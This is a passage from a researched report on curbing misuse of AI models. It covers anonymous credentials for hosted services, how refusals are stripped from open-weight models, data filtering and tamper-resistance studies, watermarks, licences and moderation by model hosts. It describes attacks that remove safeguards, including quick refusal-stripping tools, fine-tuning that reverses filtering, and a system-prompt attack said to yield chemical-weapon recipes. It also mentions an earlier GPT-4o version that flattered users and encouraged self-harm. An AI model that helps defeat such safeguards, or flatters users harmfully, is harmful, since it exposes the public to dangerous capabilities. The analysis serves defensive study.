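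The issuer knows the user's name but not x, so it cannot calculate the pseudonyms. The AI provider sees the pseudonym and the requests but not the name. Even if they compared records, the credential alone would not let them match the name to the pseudonym. They might still match them through other traces, such as an IP address, a bank card or a user's mention of where they work. The credential does little to protect privacy if the provider also requires a credit card.

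The provider can still see content and reliably link a user's activity within its own service, but it can't see who the user is. Filters, usage limits and bans after repeated blocks all work, but a lawsuit or a call to the police would still need a name from somewhere else. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI would have recognised the second account at once, because it would have carried the same pseudonym as the banned one, but the credential would not have helped staff tell the police whom to look for. Designers can add a sealed copy of the name that only a court may open. That helps with serious crimes, but a government that wants to find its critics could order the same court to open it.

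The design also prevents services from linking their users' pseudonyms, so someone banned by Anthropic could go to OpenAI with a new one. Providers could share bans if they used a common pseudonym for each person, but they could then also combine what they know about users who were never banned.

### Tokens that only count

Privacy Pass, a simpler technology, already runs on many phones. It is a set of internet standards for anonymous tokens, completed in 2024 after several years of use. An issuer checks a fact about the user, such as whether the request comes from a genuine phone or a paying customer. It then signs a batch of tokens without seeing their contents, and the user uses one per visit. The website can check that a token is valid and unused, but neither the website nor the issuer can tell whose it is.

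Apple has used such tokens since 2022 to spare people the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Kagi, a subscription search engine, introduced them in 2025 so customers could prove they had paid without Kagi linking their searches to their accounts. Apple also uses single-use tokens based on blind signatures for its Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests too demanding for a phone. The tokens let the AI servers check that a request is authorised without identifying the sender.

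Tokens enforce a usage limit well. If the issuer gives each customer 50 a day, nobody can ask more than 50 questions without a second subscription or someone else's tokens. But because two tokens from the same customer look unrelated, the service cannot count that customer's blocked requests or ban them. Kagi still charges for access but deliberately prevents searches from being linked to the customer who made them. That is reasonable for a search engine, but on an AI service with dangerous capabilities, an attacker could keep trying for as long as the tokens lasted.

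Newer designs could narrow this gap. In late 2025, the internet company Cloudflare described two that were still drafts at the internet's standards body. One lets a user show the same credential a fixed number of times without letting the service link those uses. The other works like an anonymous prepaid balance, and the service decides after each request how many credits to return.

An AI provider could use such a balance to penalize misuse. Suppose a user receives 100 credits a month and deposits 20 with each request. The user gets 19 back if the filter finds nothing wrong, and none if it blocks the request. Five blocked requests would empty the balance, much like a ban after the fifth flag, and the provider would never learn that the same person had made them. However, the user would have a full balance again the next month. Staff also could not review the five requests together, so a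 virologist with a run of false alarms would have trouble appealing.

### Lending, theft, issuers and exclusion

A credential proves that somebody passed a check, but that person may not be the one using it. World ID, which scans people's irises to issue each person one credential, had this problem within months of becoming widely known. CoinDesk reported in May 2023 that people in China could buy credentials for as little as $30, apparently registered by people in poorer countries.

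How well a ban works depends on how many credentials an attacker can get. With the earlier values, where an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a failure leads to a ban 20% of the time, an attacker with one credential has a 4.8% chance of getting a harmful answer. The chance rises to about 14% with three credentials and 39% with ten. If the attacker can buy as many as needed at $30 each, the expected cost of getting a harmful answer is about $620. That is much more than the $21 it would cost with $1 accounts, but a determined group could pay it.

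The system's privacy limits what people can lose by lending a credential, which would make them less reluctant to lend it. Because services cannot compare pseudonyms, a person who sells access to an AI account loses only that service if the buyer misuses it. The issuer could tie the credential to a fingerprint or face that the phone checks at each use, which would stop careless sharing and some theft. This check would not stop an owner willing to unlock the phone for a buyer, and malicious software on the phone might still use the credential without the owner noticing.

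Lost phones create a related problem. If the replacement contains a new x, a banned user can get around the ban by pretending to have lost the old phone. If the issuer keeps a way to restore the old x, hackers or governments could target it. An issuer could limit replacements to one a year, which would slow down repeat offenders but also make people who really do lose a second phone wait.

The issuer has considerable power, because it can refuse a credential to a person or a whole group, and a corrupt issuer could create thousands of credentials for people who do not exist. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend several issuers, so that nobody depends on just one. But one person can then get a credential from each issuer unless the issuers compare records, and comparing them would create something close to a shared register of the population. Having several issuers also does little for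 people without documents unless some accept other evidence, such as an in-person interview or a biometric scan, which many people would rather avoid.

A ban that is hard to evade also does more harm to people who did nothing wrong. Today, a customer wrongly banned because of a filter's error can open another account. With a lasting pseudonym, the same customer would be locked out until the company corrected the mistake. Few appeals against Anthropic's bans have succeeded, which may mean either that most bans were right or that appeals are hard to win. Bans that expire after a year would limit the harm from mistakes but would also let attackers try again each year.

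For everyday use, a credential of this kind would restore much of the accountability that an anonymous service loses, while reducing privacy far less than an ID check. A provider could require real names only for the few capabilities where it might need to call the police. These checks work only when users have to go through the provider, so they don't affect someone who has downloaded a model.

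## Which technical safeguards survive when the weights can be downloaded?

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter with the weights, which helps a company that wants to protect its own customers. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such filters worth releasing but trivial for users to disable.

Users of open-weight models can avoid updates just as easily. In April 2025, outside testers found that a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI returned all users to an earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. A fix would reach only the people who install it, and someone misusing the model has no reason to install the fix.

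### Why refusals are easy to remove

A downloaded model initially refuses harmful requests, but anyone who has downloaded it can quickly remove those refusals. The Financial Times used a free tool to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, for a report republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. The newspaper does not report whether the answers were correct.

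Refusals are easier to remove than knowledge because safety training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the view that such training adds a "wrapper" of behaviour around capabilities that remain intact. A model may have learned chemistry from many thousands of documents, while refusing is a single habit that it applies to many topics. An attacker can remove that habit without changing what the model knows about chemistry. Adding chemistry that the model never learned is harder, because the attacker needs accurate material and has to teach the model many separate facts.

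People can also weaken refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can have this effect, so a company that adapts a model to write insurance letters may make it refuse less often.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the weights, because whoever runs an open model also writes its standing instructions, which a hosted service would normally control. The security company Mindgard, which sells protection against such attacks, says it used these instructions to get Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce recipes for chemical weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Moonshot did not respond to CBS.

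### Counting altered models

In 2024, the model host Hugging Face listed about 600 models whose refusals someone had removed with one popular method. By May 2026 it listed over 6,000, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In October, CBS News found more than 8,000 results when searching the site for the method's name. Those results may include models that only mention the method, so the October figure is not strictly comparable. The head of an AI security company says the method now runs on a laptop that costs about $400.

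We can learn little about harm from these figures. One original model can appear many times in different sizes and file formats, and people can alter a model without publishing it. Download counts are no better. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models altered with it 13 million times. Even if that is right, it doesn't measure how many people use the models, because a program may download the same file every time it restarts and a single download may serve thousands of users.

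The purpose of a download is also unknown, because the model runs on the user's own computer. WXXI News describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. It also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. Nobody knows how common either kind of use is.

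The best evidence of harm comes from studying the harmful material. Casper et al. and Bengio et al. both report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Investigators can establish this because the images circulate, whereas someone who asks a text model for advice on a crime may leave nothing for them to find.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

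A safeguard is durable if it still works after others retrain or edit the model. Researchers have tried three main approaches: removing dangerous material from the training data, unlearning (further training meant to erase knowledge the model already has), and training against tampering, in which the developer simulates attacks and adjusts the model to withstand them.

Filtering the training data has worked best so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

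The researchers used a list of suspicious terms to flag about 8% of the documents in the main dataset. The strictest version removed every flagged document. For the final stage of training, a milder version used a second program to review flagged documents and keep those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge.

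The researchers measured the models' knowledge of biological threats with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

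The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 documents covering the missing subject. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not give them the missing knowledge, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

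The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right text could also read it without the model's help. This is a good answer when the attacker needs one fact, but a weaker one for a long project, where the model could read hundreds of papers and explain how they fit together.

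Training for 10,000 steps takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing, and that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap but expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The dataset they used for the attack, together with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

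That barrier disappears when the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering by removing all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models' predictions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences, most of which anyone can download, restored almost all of the lost performance and cost no more than $80 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

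### Stronger methods and failed ones

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data rather than whole documents. This makes it possible to remove one sentence about a disease from a document about farming and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

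An attacker starts with a trained model and only has to add what is missing, so the factor of 7,000 doesn't measure the effort an attack takes. In Rathi and Radford's own attack, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model with dangerous knowledge filtered out might not detect malicious use, a concern some other researchers share. Rathi and Radford found otherwise for medicine, at least when they filtered individual tokens. After they trained the models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more other questions. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

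Developers can also train a model to be bad at a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to make each model predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

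| Safeguard | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, suppression made the attack 20 times as long as filtering alone did. But the attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. By a common rule of thumb (six calculations per parameter per token), that would take well under two minutes on one modern AI chip. The attacker would not have regained everything, because even after a much longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model that was only filtered.

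The filtered models in *DETER* recovered after about 100,000 tokens, whereas those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted for up to 300 million. *DETER* used smaller models and measured how well they predicted text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured whether its models answered questions correctly. A claim of durability therefore depends heavily on the test.

Developers can also train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in parts they can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes doing this for biology in a model trained on Wikipedia. The method gave a better trade-off than data filtering between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge, and it worked better when documents were wrongly labelled. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing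 a module disabled that capability, and fine-tuning restored it less easily than it restored capabilities removed by unlearning. A developer could use this design to publish a model without the virology module and offer the full version to verified scientists on its own service.

Safeguards added after the main training have done poorly. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. *TamperBench* (2026) describes nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, some with extra defences, and concludes that current defences of this type are largely unsuccessful. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method of training against tampering because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. They also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats,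 but this worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' knowledge.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data has also failed. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that a later study found it ineffective. They suggest that the results depend on how the filtering is done, and complain that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare methods.

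Filtering also seems to work less well against simple behaviour than against specialised knowledge. A model doesn't need rare facts to produce insults. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image models that still produced unsafe pictures after the researchers removed every image their filter judged unsafe. With real web images, the unsafe rate was 23.1%. Further training on safe images alone increased that rate.

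### OpenAI's worst-case test

If others can remove a model's safeguards, the developer needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company tried to measure this for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to write and run code in capture-the-flag exercises, where the goal is to break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

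OpenAI then compared the altered gpt-oss with other open and closed models. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk in either field. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it was not a substantial advance. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Giving the model web access made sense, because an attacker could use the web to supply whatever a filter had removed. But the test shows only what OpenAI's own staff achieved with 2025 methods. Someone may find a better method later, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw the model. Comparing each release with existing open models can also miss a gradual rise in danger, because every release may pass by adding only a little, even if the latest is far more dangerous than the first.

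Other developers have said less about their tests. Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said the company checks its models' capabilities and releases those that pose a "catastrophic" risk only if it finds sufficient mitigations. It is unclear from either account whether the companies try to make their models dangerous before release, as a test, as OpenAI did. The maker of the removal tool says he stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

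The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, recommends more cautious risk limits for open models than for closed ones because a developer cannot add protection after release. This is not evidence that Z.AI follows the recommendation. Stronger models will also make the test harder to pass. Moonshot says its open model Kimi K3 beats some leading closed models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that a developer can watch how people use a model on a hosted service before publishing the weights.

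### Hardware, cost and skill

Large models are still difficult to run. A computer has to hold the weights in memory, and each weight commonly takes up two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes and one with a trillion needs about 2,000. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces this to 3.5 and 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The smaller model then fits on an ordinary laptop, while the larger one needs at least seven AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. People can rent these chips by the hour if they can afford them and know how to set them up.

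Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. This is probably right for anyone who has to do all the work alone, but it is less reassuring once people share the results.

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a large model. Ten of them have the skill to remove its safeguards, and 200, including those ten, can afford to run it. If everyone works alone, only those ten succeed. If one of them publishes the altered copy, 200 people can use it. If a company then runs that copy and sells access by the month, all 1,000 can use it without skill or special hardware.

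Durable safeguards are also weaker once people share altered models. A developer might make a filtered model so hard to retrain that only one group has the data and experts to do it. But if that group publishes its version, nobody else has to repeat the work. On a hosted service, each attacker has to replace their own banned accounts, whereas an open model may need to be altered only once. The safeguard can still delay the first altered copy, and it keeps working as long as the few groups able to defeat it don't share their results or sell access to them.

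A company whose selling point is that its model never refuses could monitor its customers, but it would have little reason to act on what it sees.

Anyone who uses a shared model still has to pay to run it. That cost matters most for bulk misuse, such as generating millions of fraudulent messages, and least for someone who needs a few answers and can rent a machine for an afternoon.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

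A developer that can't see how people use its model may still be able to recognise the model's output through a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text, images or sound. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the software slightly favours one half. The division changes from word to word, so a reader doesn't notice.

In a 200-word text without a watermark, about 100 words fall in the favoured half by chance, give or take seven. If the software picks a favoured word 70% of the time, the number is about 140, which practically never happens by chance. If someone then rewrites the text so that only half of the words still carry the pattern, the number drops to about 120. One unmarked text in 350 would score at least that high, so a platform that flagged texts with that score or higher would wrongly flag about 2,800 of every million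 unmarked texts.

The software that chooses a model's words usually adds the watermark, and users who download the weights can replace that software. A developer can instead train the model itself to produce the watermark, but Tse and colleagues note that users can remove it by fine-tuning or editing the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that fairly simple processing can remove, degrade or forge watermarks and similar marks. Because watermarks can be forged, detecting one doesn't prove which model made a text.

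A fingerprint identifies the model instead of its output. A developer might train its model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or compare the weights of two models to see whether one derives from the other. Either method could show that a company is selling access to an altered copy of a particular model. Researchers can also use such methods to study how models spread, according to Bengio and colleagues. But both methods require access to the suspected copy, and further training may erase the unusual answer.

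Even a perfect watermark or fingerprint would reveal only a small part of what a hosted service can observe. It could link a fake review on a shopping site to a model, but not to the person who posted it. If someone asks a model on a private computer how to make a poison and never publishes the answer, no one else will see the text to check it for a watermark.

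## Do licences, reputations and model hosts still restrain users of open weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still set rules for how the model is used. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which accompanies the licence for its Llama 4 models, bans spam, impersonation and fake reviews, among other things. A marketing agency that runs Llama 4 on its own computers to write reviews from imaginary customers breaks these rules. But unlike the operator of a hosted service, Meta can't close the agency's account or look up its requests. It would have to learn about the reviews from someone else and then go to court.

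### What a licence can enforce

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal, presented use restrictions in licences as a legally enforceable complement to legislation. Such restrictions usually rest on copyright. Copying a protected work requires permission, which a licence grants on conditions, and a user who breaks those conditions can be liable for infringement. This would help developers because copyright applies to everyone, including someone who got the model from a friend and never agreed to a licence.

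However, copyright may not cover weights at all. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that it probably doesn't, because copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the weights. Even if a court found enough human authorship, it would likely treat the weights as a functional part of a machine, which copyright doesn't protect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) takes a similar view but notes that there is no settled precedent.

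Without copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract law, which binds only people who accepted the terms. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how developers can collect proof of acceptance on the model host Hugging Face by requiring users to agree to the licence and share their contact details before downloading a model. This misses people who get a copy elsewhere, whom Meta tries to reach through distributors. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), anyone who distributes Llama 4 or a model derived from it must include the licence, display "Built with Llama", and start the name of a derived model with "Llama". If one distributor leaves the licence out, the next user may never learn about the restrictions.

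Normally only the developer can sue over a breach of its licence. The shoppers misled by the fake reviews have no agreement with Meta, so they would have to rely on consumer law. The table shows what Meta would need to prove against the agency and where the evidence could come from.

| What the developer must show | Evidence on a hosted service | Evidence with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The agency accepted the terms | Its registration | A record of the download, if the agency downloaded the model itself and the host kept one |
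| It used this model | Request logs | A notice in its product, a fingerprint test, or a witness |
| The use broke a rule | Stored requests and answers | The published reviews, or documents that a court orders the agency to produce |
| There is someone to sue | Billing name and address | The company's name, if anyone has traced the reviews to it |

A licence is easier to enforce when the licensee is a known company. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which the legal publisher Fastcase accuses Alexi of breaching a database licence by using Fastcase's data to train and run a competing public research product. Alexi had denied any breach before the suit was filed. Fastcase had a signed agreement, a named opponent and a public product that its lawyers could examine, whereas a developer of open weights rarely has all three.

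### How often restrictions reach the next user

Use restrictions spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted them by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) later analysed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that fewer than 650,000 had any licence. Of those, it classed 12.1% as having use restrictions and 61.5% as having ordinary open-source licences. The share with restrictions depends on which licences are counted. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the same site at about the same time and found that 19% of licensed models had licences written specifically for AI, which often restrict use.

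*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined have permissive licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. These allow almost any use as long as the user keeps the copyright and licence notices. A licence that bans particular uses doesn't meet the standard definition of open source, so developers who want that label can't include such bans. For most of these models, therefore, the licence doesn't prohibit the agency from generating fake reviews.

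Restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on a model. Jewitt and colleagues compared the licences of models with those of the Python programs on GitHub that use them. The two licences conflicted in 35.5% of about 362,000 links between a model and a program. When the model had an AI-specific licence, the program had a licence of the same kind in only 0.4% of links.

These figures partly reflect how the researchers defined a conflict. AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. Permissively licensed programs built on such models account for 85% of the conflicts, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Two older sets of rules, which don't cover these licences, gave conflict rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues regard the older rules as inadequate for AI. But a program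 that uses an open model often contains only an instruction to download it from Hugging Face, which still displays the original licence. A missing notice in the program is then less serious than if the program included a copy of the model.

Most of the conflicts look more like carelessness than evasion, since the developers could have resolved 86.4% of them by choosing a different licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of models on Hugging Face and found that licences also tend to change from restrictive to permissive when developers adapt one model into another. The paper suggests that pressure towards openness influences developers more than the threat of legal action does.

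None of these studies measures whether people obey the restrictions. A company can copy Meta's licence into its product and still write fake reviews, and a student who forgot to include the licence may only be summarising lecture notes. Software can detect that a program uses a particular model, but not whether anyone uses that program to harass people. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking" and suggest public channels for reporting violations, which would help only when someone notices one.

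### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Meta's Llama models to develop AI tools. As Transformer recounts in *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, Meta's public policy director replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke the company's policy, which prohibits military uses. A few days later, Meta announced that it would allow the US military to use its models.

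Journalists discovered this breach and named the user, so Meta did not have to detect it itself. But Meta could do little in response. It could not withdraw the weights, and a Chinese court was very unlikely to order the country's own military to stop using them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case as an example of how difficult it often is to enforce licence terms. The case is particularly hard, though, because few other users are part of a state's military.

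Transformer asked Meta how, and how often, it enforces Llama's terms. Meta didn't answer, and Transformer found no public case of enforcement. Meta could have pursued other apparent breaches if it had known who was responsible. The security company CrowdStrike, for example, suspected that hackers had used Llama 2 against a North American financial firm.

A possible case of enforcement came in 2026, when, according to the technology sites Techyon and AI Productivity, a representative of Meta sent a legal notice to a project that makes a tool for removing refusals. The project then withdrew the altered Llama models it had published. AI Productivity notes that Meta's legal claims were not fully public, so Meta may have objected to the missing refusals, to the use of the Llama name, or to something else.

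If the reports are right, the licence had an effect even though no court had decided whether copyright covers the weights. The project operated in public and chose to comply rather than fight a much larger company. An anonymous uploader would have been harder to reach. Anyone with the tool could still alter a fresh copy of Llama after the notice.

### Companies with lawyers and customers

A licence has more influence on companies that expect others to check their work. CrowdStrike reproduces Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License*, including the required notice, in one product's documentation. The software company Wind River keeps a copy of the Llama 4 policy in its licence catalogue. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has advice for organisations that are unsure whether the licence or policy permits their intended use, but someone planning a fraud is unlikely to seek it.

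Such companies have reasons to comply even if Meta never sues anyone. A customer may ask for a guarantee that a product breaks no licences. A prospective buyer's lawyers may review every component. An employee who disagrees with a project can point to the licence, and a journalist can ask about it later. In each case, someone other than the model's developer observes the use and can make a breach harmful to the company. How often this happens is unknown, because companies seldom announce that they dropped a project on legal advice.

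Developers can also write licence terms that apply mainly to users they can see. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* describes the licence of a large open-weight model that Meta released in 2026. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model. Meta can enforce this fairly easily because a company selling access has to advertise. The condition protects Meta's revenue rather than the public, but a developer could use the same kind of agreement to require monitoring. DeepSeek gives up the ability to set such conditions by releasing its models under permissive licences, which let any company sell access without asking.

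### Whose reputation is at risk

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* by François, Péran and colleagues (2025) states that reputational risk "often remains a key motivator" for safety measures where regulation is missing or unsettled. The report came out of a conference on openness and safety that Columbia University and Mozilla held in November 2024. The more than 45 AI specialists who attended included staff from Meta, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face, who should know what motivates such companies. The statement is still a judgement rather than a measurement, and it concerns people who build AI systems openly. It may not apply to someone who runs a model at home, whose audience is very different.

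| Whose conduct | Who can notice a breach | What it may cost them |
|---|---|---|
| A private user | Normally nobody, unless the output circulates or the user tells someone | Nothing until then |
| The publisher of an altered model | The model host and anyone browsing its site | The file, sometimes the account, and perhaps the good opinion of colleagues |
| A company using an open model | Employees, customers, auditors and journalists | Contracts, legal costs and trust |
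| The original developer | Researchers, journalists and politicians who see what others do with the model | Bad press and political pressure |

Publishers of altered models may even gain standing from a breach. Their names, often pseudonyms, appear on their work, and users who want a model without refusals will look for publishers whose models work as promised. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the developer of one tool for removing safety training gives interviews under his own name and calls that training "censorship". An AI researcher whose work helped make such removal possible told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about it. People disagree too much about removing safety training for it to damage a publisher's reputation.

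Misuse of open weights seems to do real but modest damage to the original developer's reputation. The US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warning that Llama would always be available to bad actors, but Meta later published more capable models. A developer can also distance itself from misuse, as Meta did when it called the Chinese military's use unauthorised. Concern for its reputation might still lead a developer to test a model more carefully before deciding whether to release it. Direct evidence of this is hard to find because companies have several reasons to test their models.

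### What Hugging Face bans and what stays up

A model host can see things the original developer can't, such as which account uploaded a file, how the uploader describes it and how many times people download it. It doesn't see what people do with the file afterwards, so it has to judge the model rather than how it's used.

Hugging Face's rules are fairly strict. The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, bans content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. It also bans sexual content created without the consent of the person shown. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders must take steps against certain kinds of misuse before publishing, and Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a feature that lets users flag violations.

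In November 2026, Stokel-Walker compared these rules with what was on the site. In early October, Hugging Face had removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same publisher still offered several other models that didn't refuse requests, one of them updated only days earlier. Other publishers openly marketed models for offensive cybersecurity, and the creators of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

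The word "designed" is part of the difficulty. A model that never refuses will help with an attack, but also with a novel about one, so removing its refusals doesn't prove that the publisher intended attacks. GitHub has a similar problem with tools for making synthetic media. According to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub considers a project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it. This works well against careless publishers, but a more careful one can upload the same model under a dull name, and the host would then have to test what the model does. This difficulty doesn't explain the models Stokel-Walker found, since their publishers stated the purpose themselves.

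Tools for making sexual images of a particular person leave less doubt. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, found more than a dozen from a single user, aimed at politicians and commentators. Their file names showed they were meant for use with a model known mainly for pornography. Sometimes the context reveals more than the name. Transformer's earlier investigation, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, describes a model of a young actress whose file name did not mention pornography but which was stored among many models clearly intended for it.

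Hugging Face removed some of the tools that journalists had identified in 2025. A year later, others were still online, and most of the users from the earlier investigation appeared to have kept their accounts. The removals are some of the better evidence that reputation matters to a host, because they followed bad publicity. But the effect was limited, since someone who loses a file but keeps the account can upload another.

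### Civitai and the payment companies

In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models designed to depict real people, after the companies that processed its customers' card payments objected to some of its content. Civitai was not anonymous and could not easily replace its payment processor, so the threat of losing one restrained it more than a ban restrains a user with spare accounts.

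In *Deepfakes on Demand*, published the same year, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women.

Users began saving copies of Civitai's models of real people before the site could remove them. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, thousands reappeared on Hugging Face, and a separate archive site let people look up a deleted Civitai model and find the new copy. 404 Media identified the reuploaded models with the help of data from the researchers Wagner and Cetinic. It notes that a model of a real person can have lawful uses and produces sexual images only if someone asks for them.

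If the two counts cover similar models, about one in seven moved to Hugging Face. Others may have gone to sites that nobody has searched, and more popular models were probably more likely to be saved. The most important figure would be how many people used these models before and after the ban, but neither count includes it.

### Companies that run open models for others

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* points out that companies that run open models for others can monitor use. It is less clear whether they do. Meta's 2026 model was available through several such companies from the start, and a customer who dislikes one company's checks can try another.

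Hugging Face also runs models through Spaces, a service where users can publish small apps for others to try. AI Forensics, the non-profit that had studied Grok's images, examined image-editing apps on Spaces in June 2026. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, seven of the nine most popular apps undressed an AI-generated woman on request. Only 3% of all the audited apps had any moderation of the images they produced.

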